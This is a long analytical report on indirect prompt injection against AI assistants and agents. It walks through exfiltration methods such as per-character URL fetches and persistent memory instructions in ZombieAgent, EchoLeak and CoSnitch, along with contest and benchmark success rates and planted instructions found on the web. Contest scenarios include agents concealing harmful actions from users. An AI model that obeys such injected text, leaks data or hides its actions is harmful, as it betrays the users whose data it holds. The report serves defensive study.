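ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent, two flaws in ChatGPT, show how a repair can stop one version of an attack but still allow another. The security company Radware (2025) announced ShadowLeak in September 2025. The flaw affected Deep Research, a ChatGPT agent that can work through a user's email. ThaiCERT's *"ShadowLeak" Vulnerability Exposes Gmail Data via ChatGPT Deep Research* (2025) reports that attackers could hide instructions in an email by using tiny or white text. Radware told OpenAI about the flaw on 18 June, and OpenAI patched it in early August.

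Earlier attacks of this kind had ChatGPT add stolen data to a web address and open it. OpenAI responded by restricting ChatGPT to opening addresses exactly as supplied. Radware's *ZombieAgent* explains how a later attack got round this rule. The attacker's email supplied a separate address for each letter and digit. ChatGPT opened the ones that spelled out the private data, and the attacker's server recorded each request.

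The rule controlled what an address could contain, but the model could still leak information through its choice of address. A choice among 36 addresses, one for each letter and digit, can convey about 5.2 bits (log₂ 36) per request, and even a choice between two can convey one bit. To close the channel completely, an application has to keep the model from choosing among addresses whose visits the attacker can observe.

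ZombieAgent could also persist across conversations. OpenAI had barred ChatGPT from using its memory after using a connected account in the same chat, and from opening an attacker's web addresses if they came from memory. But ChatGPT could still read its memory first and use a connected account afterwards. A file that the victim shared with ChatGPT could therefore make it save an instruction to read an email from the attacker before every answer. That email, in the victim's connected mailbox, contained the addresses.

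Radware also demonstrated how the attack could spread. ChatGPT leaked email addresses from the victim's inbox, and the attacker's server sent the payload to each one. In Greshake and colleagues' earlier worm, the assistant sent the emails itself.

Radware reported the flaw on 26 September 2025 through Bugcrowd, a company that handles vulnerability reports. Bugcrowd reproduced it four days later, and OpenAI fixed it on 16 December. Radware (2026) made the flaw public on 8 January. *Radware’s ‘ZombieAgent’ Bypasses ChatGPT Fixes, Forcing New OpenAI Restrictions*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle.news, says that OpenAI restricted the agent from opening links found in emails, with some exceptions. This fix limits who can supply a link as well as what the model may do to it.

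### The cases compared

A dash in the table means that the accounts cited here give no date or no details of the repair.

| Flaw and product | Entry point | What the user had to do | Data or privilege reached | Exit route | Repair | Reported / fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot | Outside email | Ask a work question | Company files, mail and chats in the context | Picture loaded through Teams | Removal of pictures and some links from outside content, by a second-hand account | January 2025 / May 2025 |
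| Calendar flaw, Gemini | Invitation | Ask about their schedule | Private meetings, and the right to create events | New event that the attacker could see | – | – / by 19 January 2026 |
| Reprompt, Copilot Personal | Prompt in a link | Click the link | Name, location and past conversations | Series of web requests | – | – / January 2026 |
| ShadowLeak, ChatGPT Deep Research | Hidden text in an email | Have the agent work on their mailbox | Gmail data | Web request from OpenAI's servers | Ban on altering addresses | 18 June 2025 / early August 2025 |
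| ZombieAgent, ChatGPT | Email or shared file | Ask for a mail task, or share the file | Connected accounts, chat history and memory | Requests to ready-made addresses | Limits on opening links from emails | 26 September 2025 / 16 December 2025 |
| CoSnitch, Copilot Personal | Prompt in a link, or a web page | Click the link, or ask for a summary | Connected mail, files and calendars, and memory | Web request by Copilot | – | December 2025 / 18 August 2026 |

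The attack through a link also worked on other assistants. The Cloud Security Alliance carries Varonis' account of SearchLeak, a flaw in the business version of Copilot that could expose mail, calendars and stored files after one click. Microsoft fixed it under CVE-2026-42824. Varonis' *RovoBlast* (2026) describes a similar flaw in Rovo, an assistant from the software company Atlassian that can read project records and connected services such as Slack. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant* reports that the attack sent data out through Rovo's own browsing agent, and that Atlassian has fixed the flaw.

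### How the data gets out

When data leaves through a link or picture in the answer, the request starts on the victim's device, where the page's rules or the company's network may stop it. Radware tried a version of ZombieAgent that used pictures and found it less reliable and easier to block than one that sent requests from OpenAI's servers.

Requests from the vendor's servers are harder for a customer to see. When an assistant opens a web page for its user, the vendor's machines contact the site, so the traffic may never cross the user's network. The request also resembles the assistant's normal work, as Varonis notes of CoSnitch, in which Copilot fetched the attacker's address with the same feature it uses to summarise any page.

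Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, a write-up of Copilot flaws that Microsoft patched under CVE-2026-24299, describes a leak through a preview of HTML, the code that web pages are written in. Developers who remove pictures from chat answers may therefore need to check every other place where the application displays the model's output.

The Gemini case used a shared object, a record that more than one person can read. Calendar events are one kind, and shared documents and support tickets could serve the same purpose. Suppose the kettle shop let its assistant post customers' questions on product pages. A planted review could tell the assistant to include the customer's address in a question. The attacker could then read the address by visiting the page, even if the shop blocked every outside link.

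### The lethal trifecta

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the combination of access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. He argues that any system with all three is open to this kind of data theft. All three were present in each of the six attacks in the table. In the Gemini case, for example, the invitation contained the malicious text, the calendar held the private meetings, and the new event passed their details to the attacker.

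Developers can easily miss one of the test's three elements. An assistant can receive malicious text even if it never reads outside documents; Reprompt delivered it in a link. Reprompt didn't need a connected mailbox either, since Copilot already had the user's name and past conversations. The route by which data leaves can be just as easy to overlook. EchoLeak depended on an approved Teams service, and the Gemini attack depended on a calendar's sharing settings.

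Keeping the three apart can prevent the theft even if the model follows the payload, which is the reason for splitting the shop assistant's work between two calls. ZombieAgent shows that the separation has to last. OpenAI's rules kept memory and connected accounts apart when they were used in one order, but not in the other.

The three elements together make theft possible but not certain. Some attacks don't need a way to send data out, because the harm comes from the assistant's answers to its own user. Varonis used CoSnitch to save a false note that a known software vulnerability posed no risk, and Radware altered a user's stored medical history so that ChatGPT would give harmful advice.

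### What case reports leave out

These reports rarely include success rates for the attacks. Ravia gives none for EchoLeak, and Varonis relies mainly on demonstrations. Radware's timeline lists a 100% success rate for a later version of ZombieAgent but omits the number of attempts. If there were only a few, the rate would be weak evidence that the attack works reliably.

Readers also can't use the cases to compare vendors. Four of the six flaws in the table were found in two product families, Copilot's personal version and ChatGPT, but this may reflect where researchers looked more than which assistants are weakest. The public record lacks flaws that vendors found internally and repaired without a report, and it includes few failed attacks because researchers seldom write them up.

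Aim, Varonis and Radware all sell security products and advertise them in their reports, so they have a reason to make a flaw sound new and severe. Varonis, for instance, writes that CoSnitch takes data from "enterprises", although the flaw was in Copilot Personal. But academic researchers have found similar problems. *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Assistants* (Schneier, 2025) quotes the abstract of a study that used emails, calendar invitations and shared documents to demonstrate 14 attack scenarios against Gemini assistants.

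The basic findings are more credible than the sales language might suggest, because Microsoft and Google acknowledged the flaws in their products and Bugcrowd reproduced ZombieAgent. This outside confirmation shows that the attacks were possible, but not how many users they would have affected.

It is harder to establish that nobody used these flaws before they were repaired. Aim Security says Microsoft confirmed that EchoLeak affected no customers, and Varonis has seen no evidence that criminals used CoSnitch. Both statements depend on what the available records would reveal, and a successful theft might have left little for investigators to find. EchoLeak's payload included an instruction for Copilot not to mention the malicious email, and CoSnitch's requests looked like ordinary page fetches.

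## Attack success rates in benchmarks, competitions and live applications

Simulated benchmarks, public competitions and tests of live products measure how often attacks succeed, which case reports usually don't. Published success rates range from below 1% to 100%, and much of the variation comes from what each study counted and how hard the attackers tried.

### The user's task and the attacker's

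Each test in AgentDojo, the benchmark of complete simulated jobs that Yin and colleagues used, pairs a job the user wants done with one the attacker wants done. When the agent finishes, a program checks separately whether it did each job.

Suppose a tester built such a test for the kettle shop. The user's task is to find out whether an order has shipped, and the attacker's task is to send the customer's address to an outside server. These are invented results from 100 runs.

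| | Attacker's job done | Attacker's job not done |
|---|---|---|
| User's job done | 12 | 60 |
| User's job not done | 18 | 10 |

The attack success rate is 30% if the tester counts every run in which the address left the shop, but 12% if the tester counts only those in which the customer also got her answer. The assistant completed the user's task in 72 runs, and comparing that figure with the result of a test without the payload would show how much the attack disrupts ordinary work. Scoring the user's task also helps identify defences that stop attacks only by refusing every request.

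*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) counted attack success in two ways. Its automated attacks on AgentDojo only had to complete the attacker's task, while people in a contest built on the same benchmark had to complete both the attacker's task and the user's. The contest's rule comes closer to measuring theft that goes unnoticed, but it produces lower success rates for equally good attacks, so comparing the two sets of rates directly is unfair to the human attackers.

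### One mailbox and 461,640 attempts

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest to attack a simulated mail assistant. It ran in two phases between December 2024 and April 2025, and 839 participants made 461,640 attempts, each an email to an imaginary employee. To succeed, the email had to reach the model, get past the defence in use and make the assistant send a particular message to a particular address. On the hardest level, the message had to include a profit forecast from another email in the mailbox.

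Participants knew in general how the defences worked. After each attempt, they learned which steps it had passed but never saw the assistant's reply. The organisers used Microsoft's Phi-3-medium and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. The table shows the progress of the first phase's attempts through each step.

| Step | Attempts left | Share of the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | 371,000 | – |
| Email reached the model | 362,000 | 98% |
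| No detector flagged it | 180,000 | 50% |
| Assistant called the email tool | 7,200 | 4% |
| Address was right | 6,100 | 85% |
| Message was right | 3,000 | 49% |

Multiplying the shares gives an overall success rate of about 0.8%. The search stopped few attacks, partly because the attacker's email always reached the model on two of the four levels.

The organisers also recorded how the assistant responded to the 183,000 emails that a detector had flagged. It called the email tool for 19% of them, compared with 4% of the unflagged ones, so the emails that steered the model more effectively were also easier to detect. In 21,400 of the flagged cases, it sent exactly the message the attacker wanted. Without detectors, the success rate would therefore have been about 6.6%. The detectors caught roughly seven of every eight emails that would otherwise have worked.

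The attack success rate in the same contest is much higher when counted by team instead of by attempt. On the hardest level, with GPT-4o-mini, 60% of the teams that tried to get past a text classifier eventually did, and 17% succeeded when all the defences ran together. Across the levels, successful teams made an average of 89 attempts before first beating the classifier, and 506 before beating a language model that judged each email. An attacker could use a program to write that many emails.

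For the second phase, the organisers strengthened several defences and blocked paraphrases of earlier attacks. Nobody beat GPT-4o-mini when it had all the defences. Because the organisers made these changes together, the result can't show which one helped most.

Abdelnabi and colleagues later replayed contest payloads on models that had not been in the contest. GPT-4o made the unauthorised tool call 58% of the time, GPT-5 mini 47% and GPT-5 about 23%. Attacks had succeeded against GPT-4o only 20% of the time on AgentDojo, and against GPT-5 at most 0.2% of the time on any of the agent benchmarks in an earlier comparison. Those benchmarks mostly use a few hundred payloads built from fixed templates, whereas many of the contest's payloads read like ordinary work email. A low attack success rate on a benchmark may therefore show only that a model has learned to resist the templates. The replays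 didn't require payloads to get past a detector, so their rates are not comparable with the contest's 0.8%.

The researchers also had GPT-5.4 write 500 new payloads from a list of strategies found in the contest. They did not revise payloads that failed, and 18% worked on GPT-5.4-mini and 2% on GPT-5.2. An attacker who revised the payloads could probably achieve much higher rates.

### A contest across 13 models

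*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a contest run by the security company Gray Swan. Its 464 participants made 271,588 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. The contest website hid the models' names from participants. The UK's AI Security Institute and several model developers sponsored the contest, and employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta co-wrote the paper.

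The 41 scenarios covered agents that call tools, write code or operate a computer through its screen. The attacker controls one piece of outside text, such as an email or a web page, but can read the conversation so far and knows the exact action the agent must take for the attack to succeed. In one scenario, a user asks for a summary of urgent emails, and the attacker wants the agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

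Most scenarios had two tests for success. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model checked whether the agent's final reply concealed it. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about half of those also passed the check on the reply. Its published attack success rate was therefore 8.5%, the highest of the 13 models. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest, at 0.5%.

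Despite that low rate, participants found at least one working attack in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, in about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, they found one in all 37.

More capable models were not clearly easier or harder to attack. The correlation between attack success rate and score on a difficult science test was −0.31, too weak to distinguish from chance with so few models. Liu, Jia and colleagues had found that larger models tended to be easier to attack in their experiments on models from 2023. Dziemian and colleagues think that robustness now depends more on how each developer trains its models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar science scores, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% of the time against Kimi K2.

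The researchers then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model. Attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. Attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus 4.5. A developer who tests a strong model only with attacks collected from weak ones will therefore underestimate how vulnerable it is.

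Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on agents' vulnerability to single-turn attacks, because real attackers rarely see the conversation or know the exact action to request. That is reasonable for an average attacker, but a skilled one with the same information could do better. The rates average over all participants, including beginners, and a few skilled participants contributed a large share of the successes.

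*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier contest in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models and succeeded over 62,000 times. That is about 3.4% of attempts, close to the rate in the later contest. The paper's main measure divides successes by user sessions instead, which gives a much higher overall rate of 12.7%. By that measure, the rate was 27.1% for indirect injections and 5.7% for direct ones.

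### Real instructions, tested offline

Contest organisers write their own scenarios, which may be easier or harder to attack than the applications people use. Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rethinking Assessments of Prompt Injection Attacks* with instructions from real products. They took 30 at random from a public collection of more than 200 that developers had written for GPTs, the custom assistants on OpenAI's platform, and compared them with seven standard research tasks, such as correcting grammar. The abstract counts all 37 as real-world applications, but the researchers ran the instructions on their own copies to avoid harming live products.

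The study combined every set of instructions with 185 injected tasks and 21 ways of introducing them, producing 143,745 queries. None of the three models had tools. An attack counted as successful if another model judged that the reply dealt with the injected task without refusing it.

On Llama 3, the average attack success rate was 32% with the real instructions and 12% with the research tasks. Mixtral and GPT-4o-mini showed the same pattern. Attacks on one of the real assistants succeeded 66% of the time. Cui and colleagues suggest that real instructions are often so broad that an injected request looks like something else the user wants, while a model told only to correct grammar is less likely to follow it.

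The experiment's definition of success probably widens the gap. A general-purpose assistant that answers an extra harmless question may be doing what its developer intended, but its answer would still count as a successful attack. On Llama 3, harmless injected tasks succeeded 48% of the time, compared with 13% for tasks that broke the model's usage rules. The results are good evidence that broad instructions make a model easier to divert, but the experiment involved no tools, so it didn't measure how often a diverted assistant would leak data.

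Simple ways of introducing the injected task also worked better than complex ones, succeeding 40% of the time on Llama 3 compared with 25%. The simple ones were the five that Liu, Jia and colleagues had used, and the complex ones came from jailbreaking. Cui and colleagues think this is because developers have trained models to recognise elaborate jailbreaks, while a plain request resembles what users normally type. The result concerns a fixed set of texts, so an attacker might still gain by working harder on a payload.

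### Live mail agents

*Your Mailbox Is Mine* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2025) measured how much attackers gain by tailoring injected instructions to mail agents. In controlled tests on four frameworks for building these agents, standard template payloads, which gave openly suspicious orders that had little to do with the user's request, succeeded between 4.58% and 8.13% of the time. An attack designed for mail agents succeeded in 353 of 480 trials (73.54%). It presented the harmful operation as a necessary part of looking after the mailbox, so that the agent wouldn't treat it as an outsider's instruction.

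The researchers then attacked 63 real applications. Their attacker knew only the victim's email address and could only send mail. Because outsiders can't inspect the software behind such products, the test program detected success from visible effects, such as activity in the mailbox. It ran 870 tests that paired the applications with different language models and mail services, and it hijacked every application. The first success took an average of between 1.84 and 1.89 tries. If every try had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be a little over 50%.

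The 63 out of 63 counts applications rather than attempts, as does HouYi's 31 out of 36 in 2023. Unlike in HouYi, the attacker here was an outsider. The damage an attacker can do through a mail agent also depends on what the owner has allowed the agent to do. An agent that can only search and summarise messages can give its user a false summary, but it can't delete mail or send it to the attacker.

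The results matter more than most laboratory rates because the targets were products that people could use. The products were still exposed when the paper appeared, although 22 vendors had acknowledged the risk and the findings had received 16 CVE numbers.

### Why the rates disagree

| Study | Target | Payloads | What counted as success | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdelnabi and colleagues, first phase | Simulated mail assistant, usually with defences | Contestants' own | Exact message sent without detection | About 0.8% of attempts |
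| Abdelnabi and colleagues, replay | GPT-4o as a mail assistant | Taken from the contest | Unauthorised tool call | 58% |
| Dziemian and colleagues | 13 models in simulated jobs | Contestants' own | Harmful action, usually concealed | 0.5–8.5% of attempts |
| Cui and colleagues | Llama 3 with real instructions and no tools | Fixed collection | Reply dealing with the injected task | 32% |
| Wu and colleagues, controlled | Four agent frameworks | Templates | Agent hijacked | 4.58–8.13% |
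| Wu and colleagues, controlled | Four agent frameworks | Designed for mail agents | Agent hijacked | 73.54% |
| Wu and colleagues, live | 63 mail applications | Designed for mail agents | At least one hijack per application | 100% of applications |

The attacker's effort explains the largest gap in the table within a single experiment. Wu and colleagues got about nine times as many successes by tailoring the attack to the task as they did with the best template. Yin and colleagues' trained attacker beat handwritten templates by an even wider margin.

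The task can matter as much. Chang and colleagues' single mailbox agent sent phishing links far more often than it ran a malicious script. In the Gray Swan contest, agents that call tools failed 4.8% of the time, compared with 2.5% for coding agents. Dziemian and colleagues suspect this is because their coding scenarios, built from real transcripts, looked more like the material developers use in safety training.

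Permissions limit what an attack can do, and so which successes a study can record. Cui and colleagues tested models that could not send email, so they counted the text the models wrote. A mail agent that had to ask its owner before sending anything might write the attacker's message just as often but never send it, and would look much safer in a test that counts sent messages.

A stricter definition of success lowers the rate for the same attack. In LLMail-Inject's first phase, the assistant called the email tool in about 11% of all attempts, wrote exactly the right message to the right address in 6.6%, and did so undetected in 0.8%. The 0.8% rate is the relevant one for an attacker who wants the profit forecast without raising an alarm, but the 11% rate is more relevant if the attacker only wants to disrupt the mailbox.

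### What repeated tries add

Success also depends heavily on the number of tries. If the tries are independent, a payload that works 5% of the time has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 tries (1 − 0.95^20), and more than a 99% chance in 100.

Real tries usually aren't independent, because the same conditions affect all of them. Suppose the attacker doesn't know which model the shop uses, and the payload works half the time on one model in ten and never on the rest. Its average success rate on the first try is still 5%. But the chance of at least one success in 20 tries is only about 10%, because the payload almost always works at least once on the vulnerable model and never works on the other nine.

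Repeated attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 also succeeded less often than they would have if each attempt were independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports success rates on a Gray Swan benchmark of strong attacks of 4.7% on one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100. Independent attempts at 4.7% would have reached about 38% after ten and 99% after 100. VentureBeat reports a similar gap for Claude Opus 4.6 when it operated a computer through its screen. Without safeguards, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time on one attempt and 78.6% by the 200th, while independent attempts at 17.8% would have passed 99% by the 25th. With safeguards, the rate still reached 57.1% by the 200th attempt.

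Results from LLMail-Inject also show that teams' chances of success were unequal. For the text classifier, the average number of failures before a team's first success was 89, with a standard deviation of 426. If every team had the same small chance on every attempt, the standard deviation would be about equal to the average. Some teams evidently succeeded almost at once, while others needed hundreds or thousands of attempts.

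Contestants revised their payloads after feedback, so their later attempts were often better than their earlier ones. A payload that has worked once is also far more likely to succeed than the average attempt. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again, even though those models had some of the lowest attack success rates in the contest.

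Defenders can lower an attack's chance of success between attempts, for instance by deleting the review, blocking the sender or retraining the model. The independence formula is therefore useful as a warning about small success rates, but developers have to run 100 attempts to find out what happens after that many.

### Results in developers' system cards

A system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities and safety test results. Some cards now include results from injection tests, though the developers choose the tests and conditions themselves.

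Attack success rates in Anthropic's 2026 cards depend heavily on the test conditions. For Claude Opus 4.8, released in May, VentureBeat reports that attacks on a browser agent succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and 0.5% with them, both with the model's step-by-step reasoning on. With safeguards on and reasoning off, no attack succeeded in any of the 129 test environments. The card also gives the share of environments in which at least one attempt succeeded, which is usually higher than the share of successful attempts.

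Claude Opus 5 followed in July. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on the model's browser agent succeeded in 129 scenarios. On a more general test by Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. The browser result is impressive, but it doesn't establish that browser agents are safe. If each scenario were an independent trial, a true success rate of 2% would produce no successes in 129 trials about 7% of the time. A new kind of attack could also succeed where the ones Anthropic tried failed.

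Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (22 September 2026) reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5, or better, on every injection test it includes. Anthropic tested the model as an agent without the extra safeguards it uses in its products. Such tests are useful to outside developers who may not have those safeguards, but customers of Anthropic's products should face lower attack success rates.

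OpenAI has reported its results as robustness scores, where higher is better. For its April card on GPT-5.5, it tested known attacks on connectors, the links between the model and outside services, according to VentureBeat. Cross (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* that OpenAI scored GPT-6 Sol at 97.13% against indirect injections and 99.99% against direct ones. If the score is the share of attacks that failed, about one indirect injection in 35 succeeded. This second-hand figure can't be compared with Anthropic's rates because the companies used different attacks.

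Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker allows a fairer comparison, because one organisation tests models from many developers. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports a chance of compromise across 15 attacks of 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. The Claude models were close behind Google's. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Open models generally did worse than closed ones.

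Gray Swan says it pays for the public assessments itself and controls the conclusions. But developers sponsored its contest and Nvidia helped design 12 of the tracker's new tests, so it isn't a complete outsider. Nvidia's model still had the worst injection result, so the partnership doesn't seem to have protected it.

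## Injected instructions found on the web and in documents

Researchers and contestants wrote the payloads in most of the tests described so far. A group of academics and a team at Google have each searched archives of the public web for text addressed to language models, to find out what other people plant. Most of what they found is crude, and very little of it was written to obtain private data.

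### A search of 1.2 billion web addresses

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) processed about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. This came to 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website).

The researchers collected phrases typical of injections, such as commands to disregard earlier instructions, from research papers and published attacks. They swapped in synonyms to expand the list to 3,963 phrases. A program then searched every page for all the phrases at once and found 27,860 matches.

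Many of the matches were false positives, because tutorials and news articles about prompt injection contain the same phrases. The researchers grouped matches with the same wording and position, then judged the groups, opening representative pages in a browser. They reviewed the unresolved matches one by one. A match counted only if the text worked as an instruction to a model, rather than a quotation or explanation. They accepted every match in an HTTP header, the technical information a server sends ahead of a page, because ordinary headers don't contain such phrases. They confirmed 12,075 of the matches, or 43%.

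Further searches with Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines, brought the total to 15,387 instances on 11,722 pages and 2,042 hosts.

### One page in 100,000

Only the Common Crawl results can show how rare the instructions are, since the other two searches went straight to pages that contained the phrases. Dividing the affected pages by the addresses searched gives

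9,676 / 1,200,000,000 ≈ 0.000008

This is about one page in 124,000. A service whose assistants read ten million random pages a day would still encounter about 80 such pages. Real assistants don't choose pages at random, and Khodayari and colleagues found lower rates among the 10,000 most popular sites.

The pages are also clustered on 285 hosts, with an average of 34 affected pages each, because an owner can put the same instruction on many pages with one change to the server's settings. In the combined collection, 54 templates account for 95% of the instances. The most common is a request for random numbers. Another, a request to repeat a fixed phrase endlessly, appeared on 1,018 hosts, half of the total. Almost exactly as many hosts used one custom header, so nearly all of these cases may come from a single setting that many people copied.

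Site operators wrote 81% of the instances in Common Crawl, and contributors such as employers posting job advertisements wrote 18%. User comments and similar posts, the category closest to the kettle review, made up less than 2% and appeared on 127 pages, or about one in nine million.

The researchers checked archived copies of pages that had an instruction in October 2025, and two-thirds of the copies from a year earlier already contained one. Pages whose owners had removed an instruction before October 2025 weren't in the sample, so the figure doesn't show that the practice grew by half in a year.

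### Text that visitors don't see

About 70% of the instances were in parts of a page that browsers don't display, such as headers, code comments and data meant for search engines. The other 4,608 were in the displayed parts. When the researchers loaded those pages in January 2026, they classed 2,703 as hidden, for example by tiny type or text that matched the background. Only 236 were visible, and most of the rest had disappeared.

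The test for hidden text also counted text as hidden if its contrast with the background was below 4.5 to 1, a common accessibility minimum, although many people can read somewhat fainter text. The 70% figure doesn't depend on this test.

Text hidden from people may not reach a model either. About half of the instances were in headers, which an assistant that receives only the text of a page would never see.

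### What the instructions were for

Khodayari and colleagues sorted the instructions by purpose. One instruction can have several purposes, so the counts add up to more than the total.

| Purpose | What the text asks the model to do | Instances | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disruption | Produce nonsense, stop working or run destructive commands | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protecting content or personal details | Leave the material out of training data or summaries | 4,093 | 1,795 |
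| Identifying bots | Include a telltale phrase or visit a monitored address | 3,096 | 245 |
| Unclear | Drop its task for some other one | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promotion | Praise or cite a page, product or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Data theft | Reveal hidden instructions or secrets | 13 | 10 |

The researchers class disruption as offensive and the next two purposes as defensive, but the difference isn't always clear. One of their examples combines a demand for random numbers with a notice about AI training. That site's owner may see ruining the copy as a way to protect the original. All three kinds mainly targeted crawlers and scrapers, programs that collect web pages in bulk. Some recruitment pages also use such text to catch applicants who let an AI agent write their applications, since a person filling in the form would ignore it.

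Some site owners promote themselves by adding instructions to their pages for assistants that search the web and summarise what they find. The text may tell a model to give only a positive review or to treat one page as the sole authority on its subject. Adding the text costs the site's owner almost nothing, and a customer who asks for a recommendation may not realise that a seller influenced the answer.

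The study has no separate category for fraud. The closest is a group of 48 instances on 23 hosts that promote job candidates. One was an instruction to give a particular candidate perfect marks and take points off everyone else. If a recruiter's software followed it, the other applicants would lose out without knowing why.

Of the 13 attempts at data theft, nine targeted the application's hidden instructions and four targeted secrets such as access keys. At least one looks like a joke, because it also included a request for a limerick about cheese. The attempts were much less sophisticated than the EchoLeak attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot.

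### Google's search

Google also searched Common Crawl for common injection phrases, used its Gemini model to classify the intent of each match, and had people do a final check of the results. It found pranks, attempts to promote businesses and warnings to AI agents to stay away. One site contained text meant to lure agents to a page that never finished loading. Another had instructions for models to add useful context when summarising the page, which Google considers harmless.

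Google also found a small number of attempts to steal data and some commands to delete the files on a user's computer. It judged the deletion commands unlikely to succeed, and saw no significant use of the more advanced attacks that researchers had published in 2025. These findings agree well with the academic study, although both groups used the same archive and similar phrases, so they would tend to miss the same things.

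The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gave no counts, so the rise could have been from 25 to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. The archive's monthly editions also vary between two and three billion pages, and Google didn't say whether it adjusted for that.

### Whether models obey

Neither search could detect whether any visiting assistant obeyed the instructions. Khodayari and colleagues instead tested this offline by having 13 models summarise pages containing 100 different instructions from the collection. Each model received every page in four formats, for 5,200 runs in all.

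| What the model received | Followed the instruction | Failed to produce a usable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text of the page | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Simplified snapshot of the displayed page | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| Page code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Full server response, with headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Small models followed injected instructions most often, at a rate of 8% on plain text. The two commercial models, one of which was GPT-5.4, did so in 5 of their 800 runs. In six runs across the experiment, a model identified the injection and still followed at least part of it.

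The researchers suggest that page code helps a model recognise that an instruction was hidden, while plain text makes the instruction look like ordinary content. The formats also differ greatly in length, and many of the longer inputs were too big for the models, so the low rates for page code and full responses are only weak evidence of resistance. The plain-text rate may be too low because converting a page to text removes headers and comments, which presumably kept some of the instructions from reaching the model.

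None of the models had tools, so the experiment can't show how often a visiting agent would take a harmful action. The instructions were also fixed and not adapted to a particular application, so an attacker who tailored them, as Wu and colleagues did with their emails, could do much better.

### What a web archive misses

Both searches depended on known phrases, so they would have missed many instructions in other languages, in pictures or in less obvious wording. Of the instances that Khodayari and colleagues found, 99% tell the model to drop its current task, partly because so many of their search phrases contain that instruction. The successful emails in the LLMail-Inject contest often read like ordinary office correspondence, so a search of this kind might have missed them.

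Common Crawl's archive omits mailboxes, private documents and most social media. A site could also send an instruction only to visitors it recognises as AI agents, and the crawler would then store a page without it. Khodayari and colleagues therefore describe their count as a lower bound.

### Hidden text in court filings

Some documented attempts come from lawsuits. *Mitigating The Risks Of Prompt Injection* (Smith, 2026) describes *Elliott v New York Bariatric Group*, a Connecticut case in which a man representing himself put white text in his filings. The text told any AI reviewer to agree with him and to treat an earlier ruling as a mistake. The court said it didn't use AI to review filings, but it took away his right to file electronically.

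Lawyers in Brazil filed a petition that included instructions for AI software to contest it only superficially and leave its documents unchallenged. Smith says the instructions were aimed at the court's system, which detected and blocked them. But contesting a petition is the other side's job, so the lawyers may also have been targeting their opponents' software.

Smith, a solicitor, thinks an opposing lawyer is more likely than a judge to put such a document through an AI tool. He also points out that the risk in a large collection of evidence is easy to exaggerate, because people wrote most of the documents before anyone expected a dispute, when they had no reason to include instructions for a reviewer's software.

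Both attempts to deceive failed, and neither would have appeared in a search of web pages. They became public because someone noticed the text, so they are weak evidence of how often people try this or succeed.

### Alibaba Cloud's error messages

The Chinese company Alibaba Cloud provides a command-line tool for managing its services. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that in December a developer found instructions for AI agents in the tool's error messages. The instructions were to provide the computer's login name and network address, the location of the project's code, and the agent's own task and operating instructions. None of this information was related to the developer's requests.

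He checked that the responses came over a connection with a valid Alibaba certificate and that they also reached a second program. The responses appeared only when a request carried the official tool's exact identifying string. This points to Alibaba's service as the source, though all the checks come from one person's machine and another forum user couldn't reproduce the behaviour.

Alibaba confirmed that it had sent the instructions. It said that an unusually high rate of requests had triggered a measure against automated abuse, and that it would use the details only for security. It promised to stop delivering such measures as prompts. Its explanation doesn't fully account for the developer's tests, in which a single request was enough to trigger the instructions.

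Alibaba said its aim was defensive, like that of the websites that try to identify bots by prompting them for a telltale phrase. But that phrase reveals only that the visitor is a bot, whereas Alibaba's text contained a request for information about the user and the user's work. If an agent had sent that information without permission, the user would have lost the same data as if it had been stolen. There is no evidence that any agent did, and Alibaba hasn't said whether it received anything.

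### A top risk with few recorded incidents

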